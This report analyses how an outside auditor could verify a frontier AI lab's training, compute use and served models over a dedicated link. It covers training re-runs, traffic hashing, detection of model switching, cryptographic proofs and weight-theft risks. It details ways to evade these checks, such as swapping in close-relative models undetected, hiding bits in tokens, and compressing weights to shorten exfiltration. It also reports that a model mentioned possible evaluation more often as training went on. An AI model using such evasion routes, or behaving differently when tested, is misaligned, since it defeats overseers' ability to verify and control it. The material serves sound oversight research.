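Suppose a training run takes 10²⁶ operations and each accelerator performs 4×10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. Re-running 1% of it would take 1,000 accelerators about 29 days, or 694,000 accelerator-hours. That is about 260 times the testing allowance in the worked specification. At an illustrative $2 an hour, it would cost about $1.4 million.

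A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would take the same 29 days to complete the whole run. An auditor who wants to re-run 1% of the training as it happens therefore needs machines equal to about 1% of the cluster. One way to set a committed rate for training audits is as a share of the cluster, so that it grows with the company's computing power.

#### Choosing what to repeat

The company must not know in advance which parts the auditor will choose. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a procedure that prevents this:

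1. Whoever trains the model divides the run into segments. For each one, they save the full state at the start, a list of the data batches, and the weights at the end.
2. After each epoch, or pass through the training data, they combine that epoch's checkpoints in a Merkle tree and record the final hash on a ledger.
3. The checker then chooses segments using a random number that did not exist when the trainer recorded the hash, such as the hash of the ledger's next block.
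4. The trainer keeps those segments and deletes the others.
5. The checker re-runs each chosen segment and measures how far the result is from the recorded end weights, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

The last step allows for small differences. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. A test that required an exact match might reject an honest company that had arranged its machines differently. But too large a tolerance could let a dishonest company hide small changes.

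*OVIG* (2026) describes a similar check in which the trainer posts the hashes after the whole run and reveals the full weights and optimiser states only for the intervals that the checkers choose. The training task is public, so the checkers can work out which data belongs in each interval. An AI company's training data is usually secret, so its auditor would need confidential access to do the same.

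#### Could the data cross the link?

If a company divided the example run into 10,000 segments, each would take 100,000 accelerators about four minutes. Saving a 14 TB state at the start of every segment would take up 140,000 TB by the end of the run.

Deleting the segments the auditor does not choose would save most of this space. The largest language models may see most of their training text only once, so it would not help much if the auditor waited until the end of an epoch to choose. If the auditor chose segments every hour instead, the company would need to hold only about 200 TB of recent states, plus the chosen segments.

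Re-running 100 segments, or 1% of the run, would require 1,600 TB of starting states and final weights. A 10 Gbit/s line could deliver this in about 15 days, so the link could just about keep up with the auditor's 1,000 accelerators. But the auditor would have many copies of the company's weights in another building. If the re-runs used reserved machines beside the weights, only hashes and results would need to cross the link, and almost any line could carry them.

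#### Fingerprints for every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that combines occasional re-running with a fingerprint of every update. It was meant to help researchers trust each other's published results, but it could also suit an audit.

For each training update, the software records fingerprints of the data, the optimiser state, and the weights before and after. Each record includes information from the previous one, so nobody can remove or replace a record without breaking the chain of records. A checker's software then repeats a random sample of updates to see whether the stated data produces the recorded change.

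Because hashing all the weights at every step would be slow, Liu and Sharma multiply each block of weights by a fixed matrix that reduces it to far fewer numbers, and hash those. They prove that altered weights can produce the same hash only if many of them have changed, which makes the alteration easier to detect in other ways.

Liu and Sharma tested the system by adding, removing and replacing training data. It repeated 1% of updates and detected nearly every attack large enough to corrupt the model's behaviour. A faster statistical method could not reliably detect added data. They also tried to alter a trained model without changing its fingerprint, but could not make a meaningful change that escaped detection.

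However, the attacks were spread evenly through training. The sampling formula gives a trainer who altered 300 updates about a 5% chance of avoiding every repeat at this rate, and one who altered only ten a 90% chance. Whether ten updates are enough to do harm depends on the model and the batch size.

The largest model in the tests had 2 billion parameters, 1/500 as many as the model in the table. Recording the evidence made training take up to 19% longer and use up to 11% more memory. If the same slowdown applied to the example run, it would add more than five days and about 13 million accelerator-hours, which is 19 times the computing needed to re-run 1% of the training.

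A mathematical proof that every update was correct would avoid sampling, but such proofs are still too slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model of 10 million parameters.

Reinforcement learning would be harder to repeat than ordinary training on text. The model produces much of its own training data as it attempts tasks, often with outside tools that may respond differently the next time. The company would need to save these attempts, and the auditor would need a way to check that the model had produced them.

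### Measuring traffic and electricity

An auditor can check the training that a company declares by re-running it, but this cannot reveal a run that the company leaves out. Measuring the data centre itself might help to find such a run.

Cankaya and colleagues propose placing a device on every data connection between a cluster and the outside world. The device hashes the contents of all traffic and sends the hashes to the auditor over a dedicated fibre, which is very similar to a leased line. An optical splitter gives the company a copy of everything sent over the fibre, so it can check that the auditor receives only the hashes.

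The auditor can later pick a hash and ask for the original data. The company sends the data to a secure facility, where a computer checks that it matches the hash and that the declared work produces it. The auditor learns the result without reading the data. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft for agreements between rival countries, Cankaya also favours evaluating the evidence in a facility with no outside network connection. Rival countries have even less reason to trust each other than a company and its auditor.

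The fibre for the hashes could be quite slow. If each hash covered a megabyte of traffic, a full 100 Gbit/s connection would generate 3.2 Mbit/s of hashes, about the same as the text from 1,000 test runs. The company would have to store far more data, because it must be able to produce the original traffic behind any hash. A full connection would fill about 32,000 TB of storage in a month. Cankaya and colleagues expect storage to be a negligible part of a modern data centre's costs.

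The device is meant to stop a company from getting the results of secret computing out unnoticed. It would not directly prevent the computing itself, so it would do less about an experiment whose results stay inside the cluster. It also has to be the only way for data to get out, so someone must watch the building for hidden radios and other connections, a task Cankaya and colleagues leave to others.

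Information could also leak through ordinary replies to customers. If the check tolerates small rounding differences, a dishonest company could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 accelerators at full output, this comes to 40 Mbit/s, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in less than three days. Stricter control of rounding could prevent most of this leakage.

Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 Mbit/s, though other researchers have built similar traffic filters that run at 100 Gbit/s.

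*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that compares the electric current to a GPU with reference recordings of the work its operator has declared. In tests, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

This is impressive for such a simple measurement, but the alarm rate could be a problem at scale. If each of 100,000 accelerators raised an alarm every 8.8 hours, the auditor would receive about 11,000 an hour. That rate is uncertain because it is estimated from a single alarm. An auditor could also look for patterns across many machines instead of investigating each alarm. The check can fail without warning if someone corrupts the recordings.

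### Auditing the log of computing jobs

AI companies already record much of what happens on their accelerators. *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians*, a post on LessWrong, claims that giving inspectors a comprehensive view could be as simple as granting read-only access to internal logs and communications. The log in the table would need less than 1% of a 10 Gbit/s line. Checking that the log is complete and its labels are right is harder than transmitting it.

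*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for this. AI companies would slow the research that makes models more capable and use more of their computing power for customers and safety research. Each company would publish how it divides its computing power, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify the figures.

#### What the company logs

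Every entry would give the number of GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time. The other details depend on the kind of work:

| Work | Who is responsible | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets, the AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents it started in turn |
| Running models for customers | The customer's key or login | Model, tokens, transcript, and whether the company trains on the results |
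| Running models inside the company | The user's key | As for customers, plus any AI research jobs that the model launched |
| Monitoring | The job's owner | Model, tokens, transcript, and the work it monitors |

Some customers' contracts forbid the company from keeping their data, so the log would contain none of their transcripts. An auditor would need another way to check that this work was really for customers.

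The company then converts the GPU-hours of different chips into a common unit and sorts the work using both AI and human judgement. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. This includes running experiments to improve algorithms, preparing data, training stronger models, and using models to help with any of these. Customer use also counts if the company trains on the results. In an invented example, a company devotes 66% of its computing power to capabilities and cuts this to 20% to slow down.

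The ratio used to convert between chips can change the reported share of computing power that goes to each activity. Suppose a company uses 50,000 old chips for customers and 50,000 new ones for capabilities research. If a new chip does the work of three old ones, capabilities research takes up 75% of the company's computing power. If the company rates a new chip as equal to two old ones, the reported share falls to 67%. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities in such accounting could create loopholes in rules based on computing power. Dean and Larsen would make companies publish their conversion ratios.

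#### How outsiders could check the entries

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) divides the auditor's job into two parts. The auditor has to verify that the computing it can see matches the company's figures, and that the company has no other computing.

Cross-references between entries would help with the first part. If a model running inside the company launches a research job, the entries for the model and the job should refer to each other, and the auditor can investigate any missing reference. Dean and Larsen also propose that the company's report include an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

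The report would describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capabilities research, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. If 10% of the computing in this category were mislabelled, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. At 2%, the chance would be only 45%. A reader would also have to spot the mislabelling from the company's own description of the project.

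An auditor with a link into the data centre could also re-run some of the declared training jobs, compare the traffic to customers with the tokens in the log, and measure the current to accelerators that the company reports as idle. Idle machines, which include spares and new equipment, make up 7% of the total in Dean and Larsen's example, and a company could easily hide an experiment on them if nobody checked.

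#### Weaknesses and the 6% estimate

Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. Executives might lie, or employees might conspire without their knowledge. Companies could also bend the rules without outright deception, by using computing power outside the audited systems or labelling capabilities research, which has no precise definition, as something else.

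They recommend publishing the figures through a channel with legal penalties, such as a company's financial disclosures. A chief executive and board who faced these penalties would have reason to check the figures carefully themselves.

Dean and Larsen think auditors could use further measures to limit the error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure. The figure is an estimate for a proposed system that no company has tested in practice. They published quickly because they consider the problem urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

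An error of 6% could still matter a great deal. If it means six percentage points of all a company's computing power, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities, the cap used in one estimate, might actually be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. For a company with a million accelerators, 6% is 60,000 accelerators, which could complete the example training run of 10²⁶ operations in 48 days.

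The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of computing power among the things that can be verified now or in the near future. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, thinks the technical tools are not ready to deploy for an international treaty. David is not an expert, but the state of the research supports this view, since the network device does not exist yet and the training checks have worked only on small models. A company that cooperates with its auditor could start with simpler checks of its logs.

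The link would help least with the second part of the auditor's job, finding hidden computing. To find accelerators that the company rents elsewhere under another name, an auditor would do better to examine the company's payments and its contracts with cloud providers.

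## Could the auditor trust what arrives over the link?

The auditor could trust it only partly. A leased line delivers whatever the far end sends, and the far end of an audit link belongs to the company under audit. The company could answer the auditor's questions with a better-behaved model than the one it sells, give the model a hidden instruction to be careful, or remove entries from a log before sending it. A single engineer in charge of the auditor's endpoint might be able to do the same without the executives knowing.

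A reserved channel makes it easier for a company to treat auditors differently, because the company already knows that every request on it comes from the auditor.

The auditors who worked inside AI companies in 2026 complained about redactions and missing data, but not about switched models. They could have missed a switch, so the lack of complaints doesn't show that none happened.

Auditors can make such cheating much harder, mainly by comparing answers from the reserved channel with answers from ordinary accounts and by asking for proof of which model answered. Both methods work best for models that the public can use.

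### The Volkswagen case

In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that could recognise an official emissions test. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers through a set pattern of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. When the software detected these conditions, it switched on the full pollution controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as American rules allowed.

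The laboratory measured the exhaust correctly, so better instruments or more laboratory tests would have found the same clean exhaust. The cheating came to light after researchers at West Virginia University tested some cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment.

A lab's software could tell from the network address alone that an audit was under way, whereas Volkswagen's software had to infer from the car's movements that it was being tested.

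### Official interfaces for auditors

Fairwashing means showing auditors a fair system while using an unfair one on the public. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) studies companies that give auditors a dedicated interface, as many do to comply with European law.

Their main result is that a company can cheat on a fairness audit undetected if the auditor sees only the official interface. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a system accepts women at least 80% as often as men. The company knows the questions and the pass mark, so it can choose answers that pass, and the auditor cannot tell them from a fair system's answers. Asking more questions does not help, because the company controls those answers too. Extra capacity on a single official channel therefore does not protect against this kind of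 cheating.

To test the idea, the researchers trained a simple model to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. It gave women a favourable result 24% as often as men. They then simulated a dishonest company that changed some of the women's unfavourable results on the auditor's interface. Changing 32% of them was enough to pass. For example, if the model favoured 50% of men and 12% of women, this change would raise the women's rate to 40%, or 80% of the men's.

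The remedy is a second source that the company does not manipulate, such as the interface that ordinary users see. It can be an imperfect match for the official one. In the experiment, the public interface gave people's first names but not their gender, so the auditor guessed gender from the name, with 94.2% accuracy. When the auditor used 127 of its 750 queries to compare the two interfaces, it had a 70% chance of catching the manipulation. With about 340 comparisons it caught the manipulation every time, but had fewer queries left for measuring fairness.

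Some mismatches are innocent, so the auditor has to know how many to expect from an honest company. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the company must not supply this figure, since it could declare a high rate of innocent mismatches and hide the manipulation among them. An AI company could similarly blame each discrepancy on a filter or an update that the auditor cannot inspect.

Researchers found discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections. Either faults or deception can cause such differences, but nobody would have noticed these without a second source for comparison.

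The experiment was small and used a model that only answers yes or no. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so a single mismatch proves little.

### Which model answered?

Most research on switched language models concerns a commercial version of the problem, in which a provider charges for one model and secretly answers with a cheaper one. The cheaper model may be a compressed version of the first, with each weight stored in fewer digits.

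In 2025, it was very hard to detect from the text of a model's replies alone that the model had been compressed. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell the replies of four models from those of their compressed versions, using 10,000 training samples for each version. The classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than guessing. In earlier research, similar classifiers told unrelated models apart about 98% of the time, and large models from smaller ones in the same series about 80% of the time.

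Asking a model to identify itself also worked badly. The models could often name their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of their answers about size or compression were right. A hidden instruction usually made a model claim to be a different one. A statistical comparison of two sets of replies detected compression in a smaller model less than 20% of the time.

Cai and colleagues also describe how a provider could recognise common test questions, send them to the advertised model, and use the cheap one for everything else. A company with an audit link could skip recognising the questions, because it would already know that requests on the link came from the auditor.

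A newer test, *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, is much better at catching a provider that switches models for only some requests. It works as follows:

1. The auditor sends a set of questions and collects the replies.
2. Using its own copy of the advertised model, the auditor calculates how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it.
3. Honest providers use different settings, for instance for how random the replies are. These differences tend to affect all the replies, so the auditor adjusts the calculation to cancel out any general shift.
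4. The auditor counts the replies that are still very surprising and compares the count with what honest providers with various settings would produce.

The researchers collected 143,955 replies, including some from 26 services that they judged to be honest. The test wrongly flagged each of these services at most 6.9% of the time. At that rate, an auditor who ran it weekly on one service would get three or four false alarms a year, so one alarm would justify further investigation but wouldn't prove cheating.

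The table shows the chance of detecting a switch by sending 200 requests that resembled an ordinary user's. The advertised model was Qwen3.8-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Model that secretly replaced it | 5% of replies switched | 10% switched | 25% switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative with a different design | 74% | 100% | 100% |
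| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, on an outside provider's service | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, on its developer's own service | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The researchers tried 16 combinations of models and types of request. With 10% of replies switched, the chance of detection was at least 69% in 13 of them. Doubling the number of requests to 400 usually helped, raising the 69% in the table to 93%, but detection stayed at zero for the previous version on its developer's own service.

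The failure matters because an AI company trying to mislead an auditor would probably use a close relative of its own model, perhaps with some extra training, rather than a competitor's.

Another difficulty is that the auditor needs the advertised model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of Qwen3.8-27B, but the leading American companies keep their best models' weights secret. An auditor could run the test on reserved machines beside the weights, but would first have to make sure those machines held the right model.

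*TOPLOC* describes a method in which the provider sends each reply with a short code computed from the model's internal activations. A checker with the weights can recompute the activations and compare them against the code. In the researchers' own tests, the method detected every change of model, instructions or numerical precision, with no false alarms. This fits the finding by Goyal and colleagues that access to internals helps most against swapped answers.

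### Committing to the weights in advance

A company can commit to specific models before the audit by sending the auditor a hash of each model it uses, along with hashes of the model's settings and standing instructions. After the auditor runs the tests, somebody computes the hash of the weights on the machines that produced the responses and checks that it matches the one the company sent.

The last step is the difficult one. If the company's own software computes the hash, it could report the correct hash while the company runs other weights. An auditor with full control of some reserved machines could compute the hash directly, but this would show only which weights those machines held, and customers' requests go to other machines, often in several data centres.

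A mismatch can also be hard to interpret. If a company changes one weight out of a trillion, the hash changes completely, so a trivial update looks the same as a new model. Companies would have to send a new hash with every update and explain what had changed.

Committing to hashes of its models in advance takes a company little work and settles some disputes. After an embarrassing result, the company could not claim that the auditor had tested an old version unless the earlier hashes supported this. It also could not improve a model after an incident and present the improved version as the one involved.

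### Comparing with ordinary accounts

An auditor can open ordinary accounts without telling the company, send questions through them, and check whether the answers differ from those on the reserved channel. Road tests of car exhaust similarly check whether emissions differ from those measured in the laboratory.

The comparison has to be statistical because a language model's answers to the same question vary. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 5% of one type of question on ordinary accounts but only 1% on the reserved channel. The auditor would need about 280 replies from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if it accepts a 5% risk of wrongly suspecting an honest company. If the rates were 0.5% and 0.1%, it would need about 2,900 replies from each.

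It also matters which channel the auditor uses first. If the auditor starts with the reserved channel, a dishonest company could save the questions and give the same answers wherever they turn up again. If the auditor starts with the ordinary accounts, the company could identify them later by searching its records for the questions that arrive on the reserved channel. To avoid both problems, the auditor could write many questions of the same type and send each one only once, on a channel chosen at random.

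The auditor should keep sending unannounced questions after the audit, since a company could behave well during the audit and switch models later. A few hundred questions a month, sent at random times, would be a reasonable minimum for checking common behaviour.

A difference between the channels may have an innocent cause. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce a chatbot's behaviour with the settings available through the API. What the paper calls the "middle layers" sit between the model and the user, and include routing, search, rules for using tools, and changes to the answer after the model has written it. An outsider cannot inspect these layers through either channel, so an auditor could not tell whether a new model or a revised instruction had caused a difference.

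The auditor can reduce this problem by comparing similar products, such as the reserved endpoint and the public API, and by asking the company to use the public settings for part of the audit. If the company cannot reproduce its public service on the reserved channel, the auditor should report that.

#### When the model recognises the test

The model may also behave differently when tested, even if everyone at the company is honest. The o3 study that GovAI cites gives reason for concern, because the model mentioned possible evaluation more often as training went on. Asking realistic questions through ordinary accounts should help here too, but similar behaviour over the link and on those accounts would not rule the problem out, because the model might recognise the questions as a test on either.

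### Trusted hardware

A secure enclave, or protected area of a chip, can also sign a certificate identifying the code running in it. Nuclear inspectors get similar assurance from sealed instruments, but with an enclave, the lab being audited owns the machine.

AI providers mainly use this hardware to assure customers that nobody else can read their prompts. Miller (2026) explains the steps in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*. The provider publishes its source code and a fingerprint of the finished program. The hardware signs a certificate of what is running, and the customer's software checks that the certificate matches the fingerprint before it sends anything. Public logs store the certificates, so an auditor can check later what ran on a particular day.

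For an audit, the certified program could also compute the hash of the weights as it loads them. This would remove the main weakness of committing in advance, which is that the auditor has to trust the company's report of the hash. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, and Anthropic has published a paper on it, so the leading companies already have some experience with it. Private inference also slows a model down much less than cryptographic proof does.

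However, attackers breached two providers that offered this protection in late 2026. At one of them, Phala, the breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers. The attack also involved a monitoring dashboard outside the protected area.

At the other, NEAR AI, the hardware worked as intended, but the certified code had a flaw. The software that served the models had a control route that could run new code, and NEAR AI had not set a password for it. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker reached this route through a second flaw and ran malicious code.

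A company called teemoon had reviewed every version of NEAR AI's software since July. In August, it noted that the control routes had no password, but it missed the two steps that the attacker later used. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this kind of software, done in 2025.

In both cases outsiders broke in, but a dishonest provider could use the same sort of gap to change what a certified machine does. An auditor would have to review the code as well as the certificate, and repeat the review after each update. The auditor would also have to trust the chip's maker. A certificate covers only one machine, so the company would need certified machines for its customers too before an auditor could say that they got the same model as the auditor.

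### Cryptographic proof

A provider can also prove mathematically that particular weights produced a particular reply, without revealing the weights. Until recently, this was far too slow for large models. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described the best methods as thousands of times slower than running a model normally.

In November, Anthropic and several academic collaborators released a much faster prototype called FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to check that an answer came from the model a developer claims, and suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

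In FlashProve, the provider first processes the weights and publishes a commitment, which works like a fingerprint. Then, for each request, the provider computes a proof that the committed weights produced the reply. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor.

The researchers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta that uses about 17 billion parameters for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main costs:

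| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Commit to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Download the commitment | 6.5 megabytes |
| Produce proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 accelerator |
| Send a proof | 18.78 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |

A proof takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much accelerator time as generating the reply. That is a lot of computation, but Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

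#### What proof would cost in an audit

The worked specification allowed for 4 billion tokens over 14 days. If the computation per token stayed the same, proving every reply would occupy 30 H100s for the whole period, or about 10,000 accelerator-hours, which would cost $20,000 at an illustrative $2 an hour. The proofs would need about 480 Mbit/s, compared with 0.1 Mbit/s for the text. This is a rare case in which an auditor who tests a model's behaviour would need a fast data line.

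The auditor could ask for proofs of only 1% of the replies. FlashProve produces its proofs after the model has replied (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*), so the auditor can wait for the replies and then choose at random which ones to check. This would take a third of one H100 and about 5 Mbit/s. The auditor would still get about 39,000 proofs, enough to be almost certain of catching a company that switched models for one reply in a thousand.

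These figures are only a rough guide, because the prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens per request. The agent's finished transcript in the worked specification was 200,000 tokens, nearly 200 times that limit. For now, FlashProve can prove short exchanges but not the long agent runs that many auditors care about most.

The software may also contain mistakes. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove the protocol is secure. But Pogorelec notes that it does not promise that the written description, the Lean version and the running code all match. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

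#### Is the proved model the one in use?

A dishonest company could commit to a well-behaved model, give the auditor a valid proof with every answer, and serve a different model to the public.

To prevent this, the company would have to use the same commitment for its public service and prove some of those replies too. At FlashProve's present overhead, proving 1% of all replies would add about 72% to 94% to the accelerator time needed to serve customers, which no company is likely to accept. Proving one in a thousand would add about 7% to 9%, and one in ten thousand less than 1%.

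A low rate could be enough if the company did not know in advance which replies it would have to prove. An auditor with ordinary accounts could collect replies for a month and then demand proof of a few hundred. The company would have to keep whatever it needed to produce the proofs, and the contract should treat a missing proof as a failed one.

Even then, the proof would cover only the weights. A company could use the same model for everyone but give the public a weaker filter or a different search tool. It could also have another model that only its staff use.

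### Reserved or disguised?

To guarantee capacity, the company has to know which requests to serve first, but it should not know which ones are the auditor's, because it could then treat them differently from everyone else's.

| | Reserved channel | Ordinary accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Guaranteed | Subject to rate limits and busy periods |
| Models | Any that the company connects | Usually only those on sale |
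| Settings | Fixed, with filters off if necessary | Whatever customers get |
| Dangerous tests | Possible by agreement | The company may block them or close the account |
| Risk of special treatment | High | Low, if the questions look ordinary |

The conflict is manageable because the tests that most need disguise need little capacity. If the auditor sent 3,000 questions through ordinary accounts, at 1,000 tokens each including the reply, they would use 3 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the 4 billion in the worked specification. An auditor could do nearly all the work over the reserved channel and use ordinary accounts to check that the answers received over it are typical.

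Such a check works only for the kinds of question that the auditor sends through both the reserved channel and an ordinary account. A company could answer everyday questions honestly on the reserved channel but give special treatment to requests for help with a cyberattack. If the auditor sent those requests through an ordinary account, they might trigger the company's safeguards, and the auditor would then be testing the safeguards rather than the model behind them. For the most dangerous tests, the auditor would therefore depend on the reserved channel and have the strongest reason to ask for proof of the weights.

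Long agent tests are also hard to disguise. An auditor who runs the same task 30 times, or uses tasks from a public benchmark, is easy to spot whichever account they use. Varying the details of each task would help, but it would make the results harder to compare.

#### Reserved capacity under another name

For models sold commercially, an auditor might be able to get guaranteed capacity without revealing its identity. Cloud companies already sell reserved capacity to businesses, and an intermediary could buy it for the auditor. If 50 customers had such reservations and the company did not know which one was the auditor, it would have to give all 50 a better-behaved model to be sure of deceiving the auditor.

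At the worked example's prices, about $21,000 to $40,000, this is probably affordable for a serious audit. But a cloud company may check who its customers are, and the service it sells may differ from the AI company's own app. Large-scale testing might also break the terms of use. An audit contract could deal with that last problem by allowing the auditor to use undeclared accounts and forbidding the AI company to look for them.

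It would be hard to tell whether the company obeyed such a ban. But the ban would at least turn a quiet technical choice into a breach of contract, which employees who knew about it could report.

#### Models that only the company uses

A mix of channels works worst for unreleased models, because the public has no accounts for them. An embedded auditor could send questions through the same internal service as the staff, but the company would recognize the auditor's login. A gateway run by someone independent could prevent this by removing names from all requests before they reach the model.

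Alternatively, the auditor could randomly choose past requests by employees, repeat them on the reserved channel, and compare the new answers with the recorded ones. The company could not have prepared for the auditor when it first answered these requests. This method depends on complete and accurate records, though, and a company that switches models could also falsify its logs.

An auditor can therefore check a public model against what customers get, but has to rely much more on the company's word about an internal model.

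## Would a permanent link make models easier to steal or tamper with?

A permanent, fast and symmetrical line into an AI company's systems could make its models easier to steal or tamper with, because it would give thieves a new way in and ample capacity to move data out. But much of the danger comes from copying the leased line too closely. Tests of a model's behaviour need little outbound capacity, and an auditor can have capacity reserved without having permission to use it every day.

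The company's worry is reasonable because someone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the company's safeguards, and the company cannot get the copy back.

### Seven kinds of risk

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, examines the risks of giving outsiders access to closed models. The study drew on 39 experts, mostly through three online workshops in late 2025. Google supported the project, and the participants included people from frontier AI companies, who have an interest in how these risks are judged. The study nevertheless favours meaningful access with suitable safeguards.

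Hurel and colleagues identify seven risks and rate how much different kinds of access contribute to each. A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without the access, a medium rating that the access helps, and a low rating that it contributes little. Two of the kinds of access they rate are close to an audit link. Sending questions is like using a remote endpoint, and access to computing infrastructure is like using reserved machines beside the weights.

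| Risk | What could happen | Sending questions | Computing infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers | Medium | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the company's methods to build a similar model | Low | Low |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for instance by adding a backdoor | Not applicable | Medium |
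| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets around the safeguards | High | Low |
| Accidental exposure | Someone reveals sensitive information by mistake | Low | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Someone steals an auditor's login or keys | Medium | High |
| Access persistence | Access outlives its purpose, and someone exploits it | Medium | High |

An auditor who retrains a model also needs permission to change its internals. Hurel and colleagues consider this the riskiest kind of access overall, and rate its risk as high for manipulation, safety bypass and persistence.

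The study describes its ratings as indicative and acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical. Companies disclose few incidents, and most of the study's examples come from outside auditing. One fairly close example is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. An audit link that keeps the weights in the company's data centre would avoid that particular mistake.

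### A line that is always on

A permanent connection would most affect the two risks that the study rates high for computing infrastructure. Hurel and colleagues call this kind of access the "hardest to detect and revoke".

If a company cancels an auditor's credentials after a 14-day visit, a thief who steals them later cannot use them. Stolen credentials for a permanent link could work at any time, including months when the auditor is not paying attention. If major models come out every 110 days, a permanent link gives a thief nearly eight times as many days to use stolen credentials as a 14-day audit of each release.

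Attackers already exploit trusted partners in this way. In August 2025, Google's security researchers reported that attackers had stolen access tokens from a Salesloft chatbot that companies had connected to their customer data on Salesforce. The attackers used the tokens to copy large volumes of that data.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, defines five levels of security. From level 3 up, nobody should have persistent access, and people should have to renew their permissions periodically.

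An audit link could meet this rule if the cable and the accelerators stayed reserved but the right to use them expired every day. Hurel and colleagues recommend automatic expiry, hardware security keys and a search for dormant accounts.

Credentials that expire would let a company cut off an auditor's access simply by being slow to renew them. To discourage this, the contract could make renewal automatic unless the company gives a security reason in writing, and count any time without valid credentials as downtime.

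However, a contract could not stop a government from intervening. In June 2026, the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Anthropic suspended access for all customers to avoid difficulties in complying.

### Why equal capacity is a liability

A thief could copy a 2 TB model over a symmetrical 10 Gbit/s line in 27 minutes. The text from 1,000 simultaneous test runs needs only 3.2 Mbit/s, or about 35 GB a day. If the company capped outbound traffic at that rate, stealing the model would take 58 days, even if the thief used the whole allowance.

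Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* explains that upload limits suit AI models because weights are extremely large, while most secrets, such as emails or source code, are small. If the limit is built into the hardware, even an attacker who controls every computer behind it cannot send data out faster than the limit allows. Rinberg, a researcher who has worked on the problem with an Anthropic employee, reports that Anthropic has adopted upload limits.

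But 58 days is only about half the gap between major releases, so the stolen model might still be close to the best available. A thief could also send a smaller copy. RAND advises companies to assume that four bits per weight are enough for a useful copy, which would reduce a 2 TB model with 16-bit weights to 0.5 TB and the theft to about 15 days. It also recommends a safety margin that treats the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, which would reduce the theft to about six days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports that compression can shorten a theft by multiple orders of magnitude.

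#### How tight should the cap be?

RAND gives examples of much stricter limits for its higher security levels.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of an outbound limit | Limit for a 2 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | 1% of the weights' size a year, for people who run their own programs on the weights | 20 GB a year |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 5% a year across all connections | 100 GB a year |
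| 5 | Most of those hackers' top-priority operations | 50 GB a month from a completely isolated network | 50 GB a month |

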